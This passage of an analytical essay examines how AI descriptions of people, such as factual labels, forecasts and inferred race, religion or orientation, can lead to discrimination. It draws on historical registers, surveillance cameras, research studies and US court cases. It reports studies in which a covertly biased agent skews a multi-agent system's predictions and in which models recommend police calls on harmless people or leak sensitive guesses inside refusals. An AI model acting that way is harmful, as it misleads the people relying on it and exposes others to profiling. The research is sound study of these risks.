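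Missing context doesn't explain the result. The difference remained in a further test, in which the researchers told people what setting the clothes were for, such as an office or school, but still didn't ask for a verdict. Whether people gave their verdict before or after naming the features also had no significant effect.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. How sure a person should be before condemning someone depends on how the harm of wrongly condemning them compares with the harm of wrongly excusing them, as with the threshold for detaining defendants.

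Suppose a rule bans large dogs. Someone who is only describing a dog may think that wrongly calling it large is as bad as wrongly calling it small, and so call it "large" whenever they are more than 50% sure. Someone who thinks that wrongly evicting a dog is twice as bad as wrongly allowing one will need to be 67% sure. If both are 60% sure that the dog is large, the first reports a large dog and the second finds no violation. A program that applies the rule to the first person's answer will evict the dog.

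Combining several facts can make the decision even harsher. Suppose a system wrongly reports each of three features in 10% of harmless cases, independently of the others. A rule that rejects anything with at least one reported feature will reject 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the harmless cases. A recruiter can ignore one doubtful flag on a strong application, but this rule rejects every flagged application.

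The researchers also trained AI models on the two sets of labels. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct verdicts, and in all four settings they wrongly found violations more often. Their accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels. For forum comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from using a larger model.

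This excess severity isn't discrimination if it affects everyone equally, but it could affect one group more if that group has more borderline cases. Suppose 10% of applicants in each of two groups clearly break a rule, and another 10% of the first group and 20% of the second are borderline. People who excuse the borderline cases will reject 10% of each group, while a system that counts them as violations will reject 20% of the first group and 30% of the second. Balagopalan and colleagues looked only briefly at whether the effect varied by group. For forum comments, the models trained on facts predicted violations more often, by 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women, a similar increase for both.

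A language model that gives a verdict directly may not be as restrained as people are. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) asked models about home surveillance videos and found that their answers about whether a crime was happening didn't match their answers about whether to call the police. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that a man standing near a door and reading some papers wasn't committing a crime, but recommended calling the police on him when asked separately. Versions of Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for about 40% of the videos that showed no crime. Those models are old, but *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) also found that language models portray people's reactions to broken norms as more punitive than they are. That study compared imagined reactions, so it is weaker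 evidence about how models treat real applicants.

### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be?

A description can also be a forecast, such as "This applicant is likely to get an interview." This forecast contains no advice, and it may be accurate because employers discriminate. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish such a forecast from a decision.

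The researchers wrote 697 scenarios in six areas, including hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario had two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group, usually a White man, and one from a marginalised group, such as a Black working-class woman. For each pair, six models answered one question about what was likely to happen and another about what should happen. Another model classified each answer as equal treatment or as favouring one of the candidates, and a human checker agreed with 98.8% of a sample of its classifications.

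The measure of how far a model distinguishes the two questions is

separation = share of equal answers when deciding − share of equal answers when forecasting

A model that treats candidates equally in 80% of decisions but only 30% of forecasts has a separation of +0.50. In 255 scenarios, including all those on hiring and housing, the decision question included an instruction to select one candidate, so the model could answer equally only by refusing to choose. The table gives averages over the six areas, and its last column shows the separation without that instruction.

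| Model | Equal when deciding | Equal when forecasting | Separation | Separation without forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 24% | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 18% | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 22% | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 26% | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 73% | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 98% | −0.14 | +0.02 |

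Claude Sonnet 4.6 was good at distinguishing who would succeed from who should be chosen, which makes its forecasts dangerous to use as a shortlist. In hiring, it forecast different outcomes for 74% of the pairs, always favouring the privileged candidate. If an employer interviewed whoever it forecast would succeed, and tossed a coin for the other 26%, the privileged candidate would get 87 of every 100 interviews and the marginalised candidate 13, an impact ratio of 0.15 between equally qualified people. Yet when the researchers asked the model who should be chosen, without making it pick one, it treated the candidates equally in 91% of the scenarios where it had previously had to choose.

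So the non-evaluative question can produce the more discriminatory shortlist. The harm comes from using a forecast of employers' discrimination to decide whom to interview. The forecast itself may be true and is useful to a researcher. An employer is unlikely to misuse it knowingly, but a score based on resemblance to past hires amounts to much the same forecast. The disparity should usually be smaller than in this example, because real applicants differ in their qualifications and don't always reveal their race or class.

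GPT-5.5 had the lowest separation. Because it almost always predicted equal outcomes, its forecasts would do the least harm if an employer used them as a shortlist, but it would be a poor tool for studying discrimination in hiring. High separation therefore suggests that a model answers the question it is given, and employers still have to choose the right question.

The order of the candidates had a large effect when models had to choose. Bhargava and colleagues scored the direction of unequal answers from −1 (always favouring the marginalised candidate) to +1 (always favouring the privileged one). In hiring decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 when the privileged candidate came first and −0.91 when the marginalised candidate did. The average of these scores, about −0.11, estimates how much the model favours a group, and half the difference between them, about 0.80, estimates how much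 it favours the first candidate. All six models favoured the first candidate, and in hiring all six leaned towards the marginalised candidate when both orders were averaged.

The order of applicants could be a problem when they are sorted by score before a second model compares them. A small advantage in the first score would put someone at the top of the list, and that position could then help them again. The experiment used applicants with identical qualifications, so the effect may be weaker when one is clearly better. Randomising the order, or asking twice with the order reversed, would remove most of the effect.

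People disagree about whether models should treat the candidates equally. Supporters of affirmative action may think that an employer should favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, could support the same choice. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their measure is useful on either view because it ignores which candidate a model favours. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a model that forecast discrimination accurately but always chose the marginalised candidate when deciding would give no equal answers to either question. Its separation would be zero even though it distinguished the two questions perfectly.

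The results also depend on wording. With a simpler prompt, removing the word "likely" from the forecast question reduced GPT-OSS 120B's separation from 0.51 to 0.06, apparently because the model no longer treated the question as a forecast. A provider whose product asks for "the expected outcome" can't assume that a model will respond the same way as it would to "the likely outcome".

### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

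A chain of AI models can treat groups unfairly even if every model in it treats them fairly. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that individually fair decision procedures can be unfair in combination. In one of their examples, a student needs both a college place and enough financial aid to accept it. Even if the admissions and aid decisions are each fair, similar students may not have similar chances of attending.

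The same can happen in hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and one model checks their skills while another checks whether they can work weekends. Each check passes 50 men and 50 women, so each has an impact ratio of 1. But 40 men and only 20 women pass both, perhaps because the most experienced women more often care for relatives at weekends. The two checks together have an impact ratio of 0.5, and neither model's supplier could have discovered this from its own results.

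Two groups with the same average success rate can have different outcomes over several checks, even when the checks are independent. In a numerical example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of success, while half of group A have a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs to succeed only once, 93.75% of group B succeed, but only 87.5% of group A. If people instead have to pass twice, as in a chain with two stages, group B is at a disadvantage, with 56.25% succeeding compared with 62.5% of group A.

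Dwork and Ilvento warn against drawing strong conclusions from such gaps between groups. When one success is enough, the weakest people's chance rises from 50% to 75%. In the chain, it falls to 25%. The strongest people's chance stays at 100% in both cases, so individuals' chances become more similar in the first case, even though the group averages move apart, and less similar in the second. A company that checks only the averages would miss this difference.

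Small disadvantages also multiply across stages. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows this for a company that selects people for interviews and then hires from that group. If qualified women pass each stage at 90% of the rate for qualified men, they pass two stages at 81% of the men's rate and three at 73%. Each stage is above the usual warning threshold of 80%, but the three together fall below it. Unfair stages can also cancel out, so a provider can't tell from its own stage whether the whole process is fair.

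A score may also depend on who else is on the shortlist. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) points out that a shortlisting step can be fair on its own and still skew the final result. For example, a system might shortlist equally good men and women equally often, but place the women in batches with stronger rivals. If a second model then scores people relative to their batch, the women will get lower scores.

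A further problem can arise when language models read one another's reasoning. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) had chains of four agents choose among three people in 70 scenarios. Each agent saw the earlier agents' reasoning and divided its preference among the three. The preferences became more lopsided along the chain with all eight models tested, and adding purely objective text could make this happen much faster. Giving the agents different professions or tasks didn't prevent it. The study counts any move away from an even split as bias, even a shift from 60% to 70% for whoever was already ahead, so some of the increase may be growing confidence in an arbitrary choice. But the chains also tended to favour younger people, women and Black people.

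In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one agent described patterns in data about students and a second predicted who would fail a maths course. When the researchers secretly instructed only the first agent to favour women, the gap between women's and men's predicted failure rates shifted by 23 percentage points with Gemini 3, about 7 points with GPT-5.4 and close to zero with DeepSeek-V3.2. The harm a biased description does therefore depends heavily on which model reads it, and the provider of the description may not know which model that is.

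Wu and colleagues also added a conventional statistical model that made its own predictions, and a judge agent that decided when it and the language model disagreed. These additions reduced the effect by an average of 74% when only the predicting agent was biased, but worked less well when every agent was biased. With Gemini 3, biasing the three agents one at a time shifted the gap by 8, 10 and 1 points, but biasing all of them shifted it by 37. The biased predicting agent disagreed with the statistical model more often, and those disagreements went to a judge with the same bias.

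## What if the description is all that someone needs in order to discriminate?

Most of the discrimination discussed so far came from a biased system, a careless reader or both. But some users have decided whom to treat badly before they see any output. A landlord who wants no Muslim tenants only needs to know which applicants are Muslim. A neutral line such as "Religion (estimated): Muslim" is enough, even if the software doesn't recommend rejecting anyone.

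The providers' first and third premises can both be true here. The line doesn't judge the applicant, and it doesn't affect how the landlord weighs anything, because the landlord had already decided. Removing evaluative words from the output would change nothing. The line is harmful because it spares the landlord a search that might have been too slow, expensive or uncertain to attempt.

### Registers that made people easy to find

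In the 1930s the Netherlands was building a register of its whole population. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a study of how states have misused population data, quotes the official H. W. Methorst, who wrote in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". Methorst expected it to simplify local administration and help social research. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) notes that municipal registers also commonly recorded religion.

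In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Historians believe that almost everyone complied, partly because the authorities already had most people's religion on file. Amsterdam officials checked the forms against the city's register and marked the cards of Jewish residents with a "J". J. L. Lentz, who ran the national registration office, created special registers of Jews and Roma. According to the archive entry for one of his letters, *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities*, the SS used these records, the identity cards and "dot maps" of where Jews lived to draw up lists for deportation.

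It is hard to say how many deaths the register caused. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 27% of the 140,000 people whom the Nazis counted as Jewish survived, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. The historian Johan Blom attributes this mainly to the efficient Dutch bureaucracy, especially its near-complete register and hard-to-forge identity cards. Others point to the strength of the SS in the occupation government, or to a resistance that organised too late. Within the Netherlands, survival ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland. Registration can't explain that difference, since it covered the whole country, but it may have lowered survival everywhere.

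As further evidence, Seltzer and Anderson point out that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think this was because many refugees avoided registration, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that hardly anyone refused to register. Croes cites another explanation, that German Jews knew what to expect from the Nazis and tried to save themselves sooner.

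A 1929 law barred anyone from using US census answers "to the detriment of the person or persons" they described. The 1940 census recorded race. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau began to publish figures on Japanese Americans. It later gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small districts and maps showing how many lived on each block. It also sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help the army remove them from their homes and intern them.

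Seltzer and Anderson use the term "mesodata" for counts of people in areas so small that officials can use the counts to find them. Macrodata are totals for a country or large region, and microdata are records of individuals. Soldiers with a map showing 14 Japanese Americans on one block know which block to search, even though the map names nobody.

Anderson and Seltzer (2006), in *Discussion*, use government archives to show that the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, then lobbied to remove the legal protection for individual records. Congress removed it in March 1942. In 2007 the two researchers found evidence that the bureau had disclosed names as well. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the Secret Service had asked in August 1943 for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. According to Fordham University, the researchers said the bureau had broken no law, because the wartime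 act permitted such disclosures.

A federal commission later blamed the internment on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". The census tables recorded only race and place, and the government added the belief that people of Japanese descent were disloyal.

In Rwanda, local offices had classified people as Hutu or Tutsi for decades, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used those records to plan killings. Officials who keep such records don't have to share the killers' aims. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson reviewed, statisticians seemed to cooperate more out of professional zeal and opportunism than out of ideology.

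### Cameras that label faces

Some Chinese surveillance systems list ethnicity next to ordinary visible features. IPVM, a surveillance research firm, found that the manufacturer Hikvision had advertised a camera that reported people's sex, their ethnicity ("such as Uyghurs, Han") and whether they wore glasses. Hikvision deleted the page after IPVM asked about it. Gizmodo, summarising a 2019 *New York Times* investigation, describes a police database with the tags "rec_gender", "rec_sunglasses" and "rec_uygur". The Uyghur tag is no more evaluative than the sunglasses tag, but being tagged as Uyghur is dangerous because the Chinese state has detained Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the north-west, in internment camps.

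According to The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019), police in one city used a facial recognition system 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. Almost two dozen police departments had sought similar technology since 2018. Healy (2021), in testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, quoted several police tenders, including one for "automatic labeling of captured faces" by age, gender and ethnicity. In the passages Healy quotes, the police requested labels but no advice on how to act on them.

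In a more recent case from Russia, a St Petersburg official said in February 2025 that the city would add ethnic recognition to 8,000 street cameras to prevent "ethnic enclaves" (Meduza, 2025). By August about 50,000 cameras had the function, a figure that the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) repeats in *Surveillance of the population*. The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the “ethnic affiliation”* quotes another official, Igor Nikonov, who said that the system sorts people into six types and finds concentrations of them in particular districts. He continued, "Based on this data, law enforcement agencies make corresponding decisions."

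Hiring and tenant-screening companies describe the same division of labour, in which the software supplies information and someone else decides. This division does not protect migrants in St Petersburg. ADC Memorial (2025), a human rights group, calls the plan ethnic profiling aimed at persecuting migrants. The concentrations Nikonov described are also mesodata, so the police could act on them without first identifying anyone.

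Meduza doubted that the technology would work, and the city has published no results. An inaccurate system would still do harm, because the police would also stop people it misclassified as members of a targeted group.

### What a system can infer about a person

The Dutch and American governments had to ask people for their religion or race. Software can now estimate such traits from material people share for other reasons. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues built a model to predict them from the Facebook pages 58,000 volunteers had "liked". Given one Black and one White user, the model distinguished them correctly 95% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican.

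In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a model to predict sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, the model correctly identified the gay person in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might explain part of the difference in faces. Critics, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell, replied that the model had probably relied on glasses, make-up, beards and camera angles. People choose these for a dating profile, so the result may not hold for passport photos.

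A model's accuracy on pairs also overstates how well it can find people. Suppose 70 of 1,000 men are gay, and the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread among gay and straight men. A model that gets 81% of pairs right can classify about 73% of each group correctly. It would label 51 of the 70 gay men as gay, but also 249 of the 930 straight men. Five out of six of the men it labeled gay would be straight. This is a good reason to distrust the label, though a government that persecutes gay men might act on it anyway.

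Language models removed the need to train a special model. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments with about 85% accuracy. The study's main weakness was that the answers it counted as correct came from people who had read the same users' comments, so it measured how well GPT-4 matched careful human readers on profiles that contained clues. It didn't cover race, religion or sexual orientation.

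Newer studies check the models' guesses against people's own records or behaviour. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models people's names, usually with a rough location, and compared the answers with official records. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments on non-political topics. The table gives the best results.

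| Material | What the model inferred | Result | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and counties of Florida voters | Race (four groups) | 84% correct | 25% |
| Names of Lebanese voters | Religious sect (seven groups) | 64% correct | 14% |
| Names in land records from Bihar, India | Caste category (four groups) | 74% correct | 25% |
| Non-political Reddit comments | Party | F1 score of 0.80 | 0.50 |

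An F1 score accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and it is close to the share of correct answers when the groups are equally large, as they were here. The score was only 0.61 when the model used comments from a single forum, and it rose when the model pooled its guesses about each user. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums, so people with weaker political views would be harder to classify.

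Accuracy varied greatly between groups. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in Dasanaike's study, recognised 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 12% of Roman Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. It recognised 82% of Black voters in Florida, compared with 49% for the standard research method, which combines surnames with census data about where people live.

Images and videos reveal other traits. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), the best model estimated people's age from everyday videos with 88% accuracy, compared with 56% for human viewers. The paper's accuracy figures can mislead, because models could answer "unknown". One model's answers about occupation were right 77% of the time, but it gave an answer for only 3.5% of the videos. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models could infer age and health status from people's photo collections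 more accurately than personality. Text contains signs of illness too. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues compared Facebook posts with medical records. Given one patient with depression and one without, their model correctly identified which was which 69% of the time.

These figures come from models that are no longer the strongest, so they probably understate what is possible for race, religion and politics. The evidence for sexual orientation is much weaker.

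### Rules on the description itself

Some safeguards prevent systems from producing such labels at all. OpenAI's ban on classifying people by their traits also covers biometric data and inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy forbade using its models to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces. These rules bind customers, and the companies also train their models to refuse such requests.

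OpenAI trained GPT-4o, which can listen and speak, to refuse to guess a speaker's race, religion or intelligence, because a recording gives no good basis for an answer. The model may still describe the speaker's accent in cautious terms. According to OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, training raised the share of correct responses in the company's tests from 60% to 84%. This rule excludes baseless guesses, but an employer who wants to avoid hiring immigrants may need only a description of the accent to discriminate.

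Refusals differ between models and can be incomplete. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests, found that versions of Claude and Gemini refused every request to predict age or ethnicity from a photo, while GPT-4V was the most successful at predicting private attributes. In one refusal quoted in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a model asked to judge sexual orientation from a pair of photos called the task impossible and inappropriate, but added that "Image B exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". A user looking for a target could act on that remark and ignore the rest of the answer.

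A developer's rules also cover only that developer's models. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's supervision. Dasanaike found that small models trained for the purpose and run on an ordinary computer could beat the standard method. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found in *Hidden Signals in Language* that even simple classifiers could often predict attributes such as gender and country of origin from Reddit comments better than a naive guess.

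Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned anyone from selling or using a system in the EU that sorts individuals by what it infers from their faces or other biometric data about their race, religion, philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban applies even if no harmful decision follows, so the law doesn't treat these descriptions as harmless until someone acts on them.

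The ban still leaves a good deal open:

- It covers biometric data only. A system that infers religion from names or politics from comments falls outside it, though data protection law may forbid the same thing.
- Its list omits health, disability, age and sex.
- It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data sets, and refers separately to sorting biometric data in law enforcement. From the wording alone, it isn't obvious how much this would allow the police to do.
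- The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
- A European company could still build such a system for a police force elsewhere.

### Why auditors need the same estimates

A complete ban on inferring race would also protect organisations that discriminate without knowing it. The US tax authority, the IRS, doesn't ask taxpayers for their race, so for a long time nobody could tell whether it audited Black and White taxpayers equally. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from names and neighbourhoods for about 148 million tax returns. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though the software that chose whom to audit had no data on race. The IRS later confirmed the disparity and promised changes.

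Rough estimates can be good enough for this purpose. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones, the groups are equally large, and a model labels 80% of each correctly. Among applicants labelled Black, 80% are Black and 20% White, so the refusal rate is 28%. Among those labelled White it is 22%. If a share *a* of the labels is correct, then

observed gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

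With *a* = 0.8, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6, and an auditor who knows *a* can calculate the true gap. Somebody who used the same labels to reject Black applicants would get the race of one applicant in five wrong and couldn't correct these errors, because the calculation works only for groups.

It also assumes that mistakes in the labels are unrelated to refusals. Dasanaike reports that the standard method tends to misclassify members of minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as White. The people still labelled Black will then be poorer than Black applicants in general, and if the misclassified applicants are refused less often, the gap may look larger than it is. Language models made this mistake less often, which makes an audit fairer but also makes it easier to find individuals.

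The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they limit access and later delete the data. A chatbot that refuses every question about ethnicity has no such exception, so a tenants' group would need another tool to check a landlord's decisions for bias.

### Restricting the content, the purpose or the customer

Providers and governments can restrict what a description contains, what people may use it for, or who receives it.

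| Restriction | Example | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Dutch registers without religion since the war | Names and other features reveal the same thing | Discrimination is harder to measure |
| Purpose | The US census law of 1929 | Governments change the law, or someone copies the data | Somebody has to enforce the limit for as long as the data exist |
| Customer | US trade restrictions on Chinese surveillance companies | Another supplier steps in, or the buyer hides its aim | The provider has to investigate buyers |

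Restricting content is the most reliable method when the data don't exist anywhere else. The Dutch government removed religion from both the register and the census soon after the war. But Seltzer and Anderson point out that nobody can predict which facts a persecutor will want, since regimes have also targeted city dwellers and educated people. And minority groups in the United States and Britain have often asked for more detailed statistics about themselves, to support programmes against discrimination.

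Rules that limit how data may be used keep its benefits but are easier to break. In December 2025 a judge allowed Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, to share some details about immigrants without lawful status with the immigration agency ICE. In January officials sent ICE data on millions of people, including legal residents. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the data to Palantir, a data analysis company. ICE said it had deleted the file, but a wider search then found that half a dozen users had copies. ICE said it hadn't used the file for law enforcement, and Palantir said the data had been purged.

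Palantir also supplies ICE with an app called ELITE, which maps potential deportation targets and gives a "confidence score" for each address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. Immigration law does require ICE to consider immigration status, so this isn't the same as labelling Uyghurs. But people gave Medicaid their addresses to get health care, and the information didn't stay within the limits set by a court order. Human review would not necessarily help either. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises ICE's parent department for avoiding the "high-risk" label for its AI tools by arguing that a person reviews the output. A reviewer can catch a wrong address, but won't object to a correct one if the aim is to find that person.

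Refusing certain customers makes the most sense when the buyer's intentions are well known, as with a police force that asks for Uyghur detection. The United States has put Dahua, Megvii and Huawei on a list that restricts their purchases of American products, according to ID Tech Wire. These restrictions may slow such companies down, but they don't remove the demand for Uyghur detection. China's Ministry of Public Security includes Uyghur recognition in its guidelines for face recognition, according to IPVM, so a Chinese supplier that refuses may lose police contracts.

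Hikvision said it had phased out minority recognition in 2018. Yet *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (The China Project, 2023) describes a $6 million government contract from December 2022 that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection. Rollet and Kashga (2023) reported in October that a current guide to Hikvision's software listed the question "are they an ethnic minority".

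A company that sells tenant reports to thousands of landlords can't investigate them all, and landlords who intend to discriminate won't say so. Leaving religion and ethnicity out of the reports is therefore a better safeguard than a clause in the contract. The company can still estimate these characteristics separately to check for discrimination. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept its answers in one file, people's identities in another, and the link between the two in a foreign country, where domestic courts couldn't reach it.

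A hiring platform could use a simpler version, showing an employer the impact ratio for each racial group without showing the recruiter any applicant's estimated race, as long as the groups were large enough to hide individuals. The ratios would not help a prejudiced recruiter discriminate. The platform would still hold the individual estimates, which a government could demand or a thief could steal, so it should delete them after the audit.

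## Whom does the law hold responsible, the describer or the user?

The providers' fourth premise is that the user is responsible for a decision. Applicants who sue must take a position on this when they name a defendant. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled in several cases where one company described a person and another rejected that person. The rulings differ, partly because the courts applied different laws and partly because the providers played different roles.

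### A refusal over a shoplifting charge

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo with a severe brain injury. In April 2016 his mother, Carmen, asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked his record with CrimSAFE, a program sold by the tenant-screening company CoreLogic. The report read "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager told Carmen that her son couldn't move in.

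In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out what WinnResidential and CoreLogic each controlled. WinnResidential chose which records CoreLogic's program should look for, by type, seriousness and age. CoreLogic let landlords go back up to 99 years for convictions and up to seven years for charges. By default, every user could see the details of a record, but WinnResidential switched this off for on-site staff because it worried that their commissions might influence them. Those staff saw only whether the program had found anything, with a message telling them to check whether the records applied to the applicant and then follow the landlord's own policies, which the leasing agent didn't do.

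The program had found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Carmen Arroyo learned this from WinnResidential eight months after the refusal. She sent her son's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which withdrew the charge. In June 2017, ten days after a hearing on her complaint to a state agency, WinnResidential let him move in. By then he had spent an extra year in a nursing home.

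In its answer to her complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing "the facts behind the criminal background findings", because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord makes the decision. Before the refusal, nobody at either company seems to have considered whether an unproven shoplifting charge made a man with a severe brain injury an unsuitable tenant.

Carmen Arroyo also tried to get the report from CoreLogic. The company first asked for a power of attorney, which her son was no longer able to grant. It later agreed to accept the court certificate that made her his conservator, or legal guardian, but the copies she sent didn't show the required seal. The trial court awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages for the months when CoreLogic asked for the wrong document. The appeals court reversed this because she had never sent a valid copy.

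### Why CoreLogic won

The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic had done this by supplying a tool that screens people by criminal record, which has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy organisation, made the same argument for African American applicants. The appeals court dismissed the Center's claim because spending money to oppose CoreLogic didn't count as an injury.

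In 2020 the trial court thought that CoreLogic might have caused the refusal, partly because of how the company sorted offences. Landlords had to choose from 36 categories that CoreLogic had written, and one combined vandalism with certain traffic accidents, which the company conceded had no bearing on whether someone would be a good tenant. A landlord who wanted to exclude vandals had to exclude those drivers too. But after a ten-day trial, the court decided in 2023 that the Act didn't apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord made the decisions.

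On 20 February 2026 the appeals court rejected that reasoning but kept the result. It held that the Act "does not exclude any class of defendants", and noted that courts had already applied it to banks, insurers, estate agents and a local government. A screening company therefore can't escape liability just because it isn't the landlord.

However, anyone who sues must also prove proximate cause, which means that the harm followed directly from the defendant's conduct. It isn't enough that the defendant could foresee the harm. In this case the landlord's own choices came in between, including which records to search for, who would see them, what message would accompany them and whether to reject the applicant. The court concluded that CoreLogic hadn't caused the refusal, so it didn't have to decide whether the screening policy had an unlawful disparate impact.

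Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges without convictions. The court answered that federal law allows companies to report such records, and that making them available doesn't in itself violate the Act. Arroyo also relied on an employment case in which an employer was liable because a biased supervisor's false complaints led a senior manager, who wasn't biased, to fire someone. The court saw no parallel, because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that the landlord had asked for under the landlord's own policy.

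The US Department of Justice had argued for a different approach in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023. It compared screening companies to home insurers. Courts had held that an insurer can make housing unavailable by refusing cover, because banks won't lend without it, even though the banks could change that rule. The department argued that a good screening report has become a similar requirement for renting. It also quoted CoreLogic's marketing, which promised landlords a product that "automates the evaluation of criminal records". It proposed asking whether particular features of the product cause or predictably will cause a racial disparity, and looking at evidence such as how often landlords depart from the product's results.

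An insurer decides for itself whom to refuse, while CoreLogic searched for what the landlord had specified, which weakens the insurance comparison. The marketing is better evidence. The appeals court agreed with the trial court that no landlord could reasonably believe CoreLogic makes housing decisions for them. But WinnResidential had said it trusted the reports without knowing the facts behind them, which the appeals court mentioned only as background, not in its analysis of causation.

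The ruling is the strongest legal support for the providers' fourth premise, but it depends on facts that don't hold for many AI products. A landlord can specify "felony convictions in the last five years", but a recruiter who buys a conscientiousness score usually can't specify what counts as conscientious, because that definition is already built into the provider's model.

### Workday as the employers' agent

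Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down for all of them. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

The federal employment laws he relies on apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's "any agent". In January 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint because it didn't show that Workday was an agent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He added detail, and the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the new version to proceed. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it,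 such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview.

Lin used a spreadsheet to explain the limits of this rule. If an employer sorts people by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that made the program isn't the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did play a part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth."

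She also described a hypothetical case in which nobody would be responsible if providers were exempt. In it, a provider secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for agents, it seems the applicants could sue neither the employers nor the provider for intentional discrimination.

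Lin dismissed other parts of the suit. Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers, and Mobley hadn't shown that Workday meant to discriminate. Under the case law, a company's knowledge that its policy will affect a group badly isn't enough to show intent. So a provider whose audit finds a gap between groups in its trait scores doesn't commit disparate treatment just by continuing to sell them, although the gap could still support a disparate impact claim.

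### Is "low match" a recommendation?

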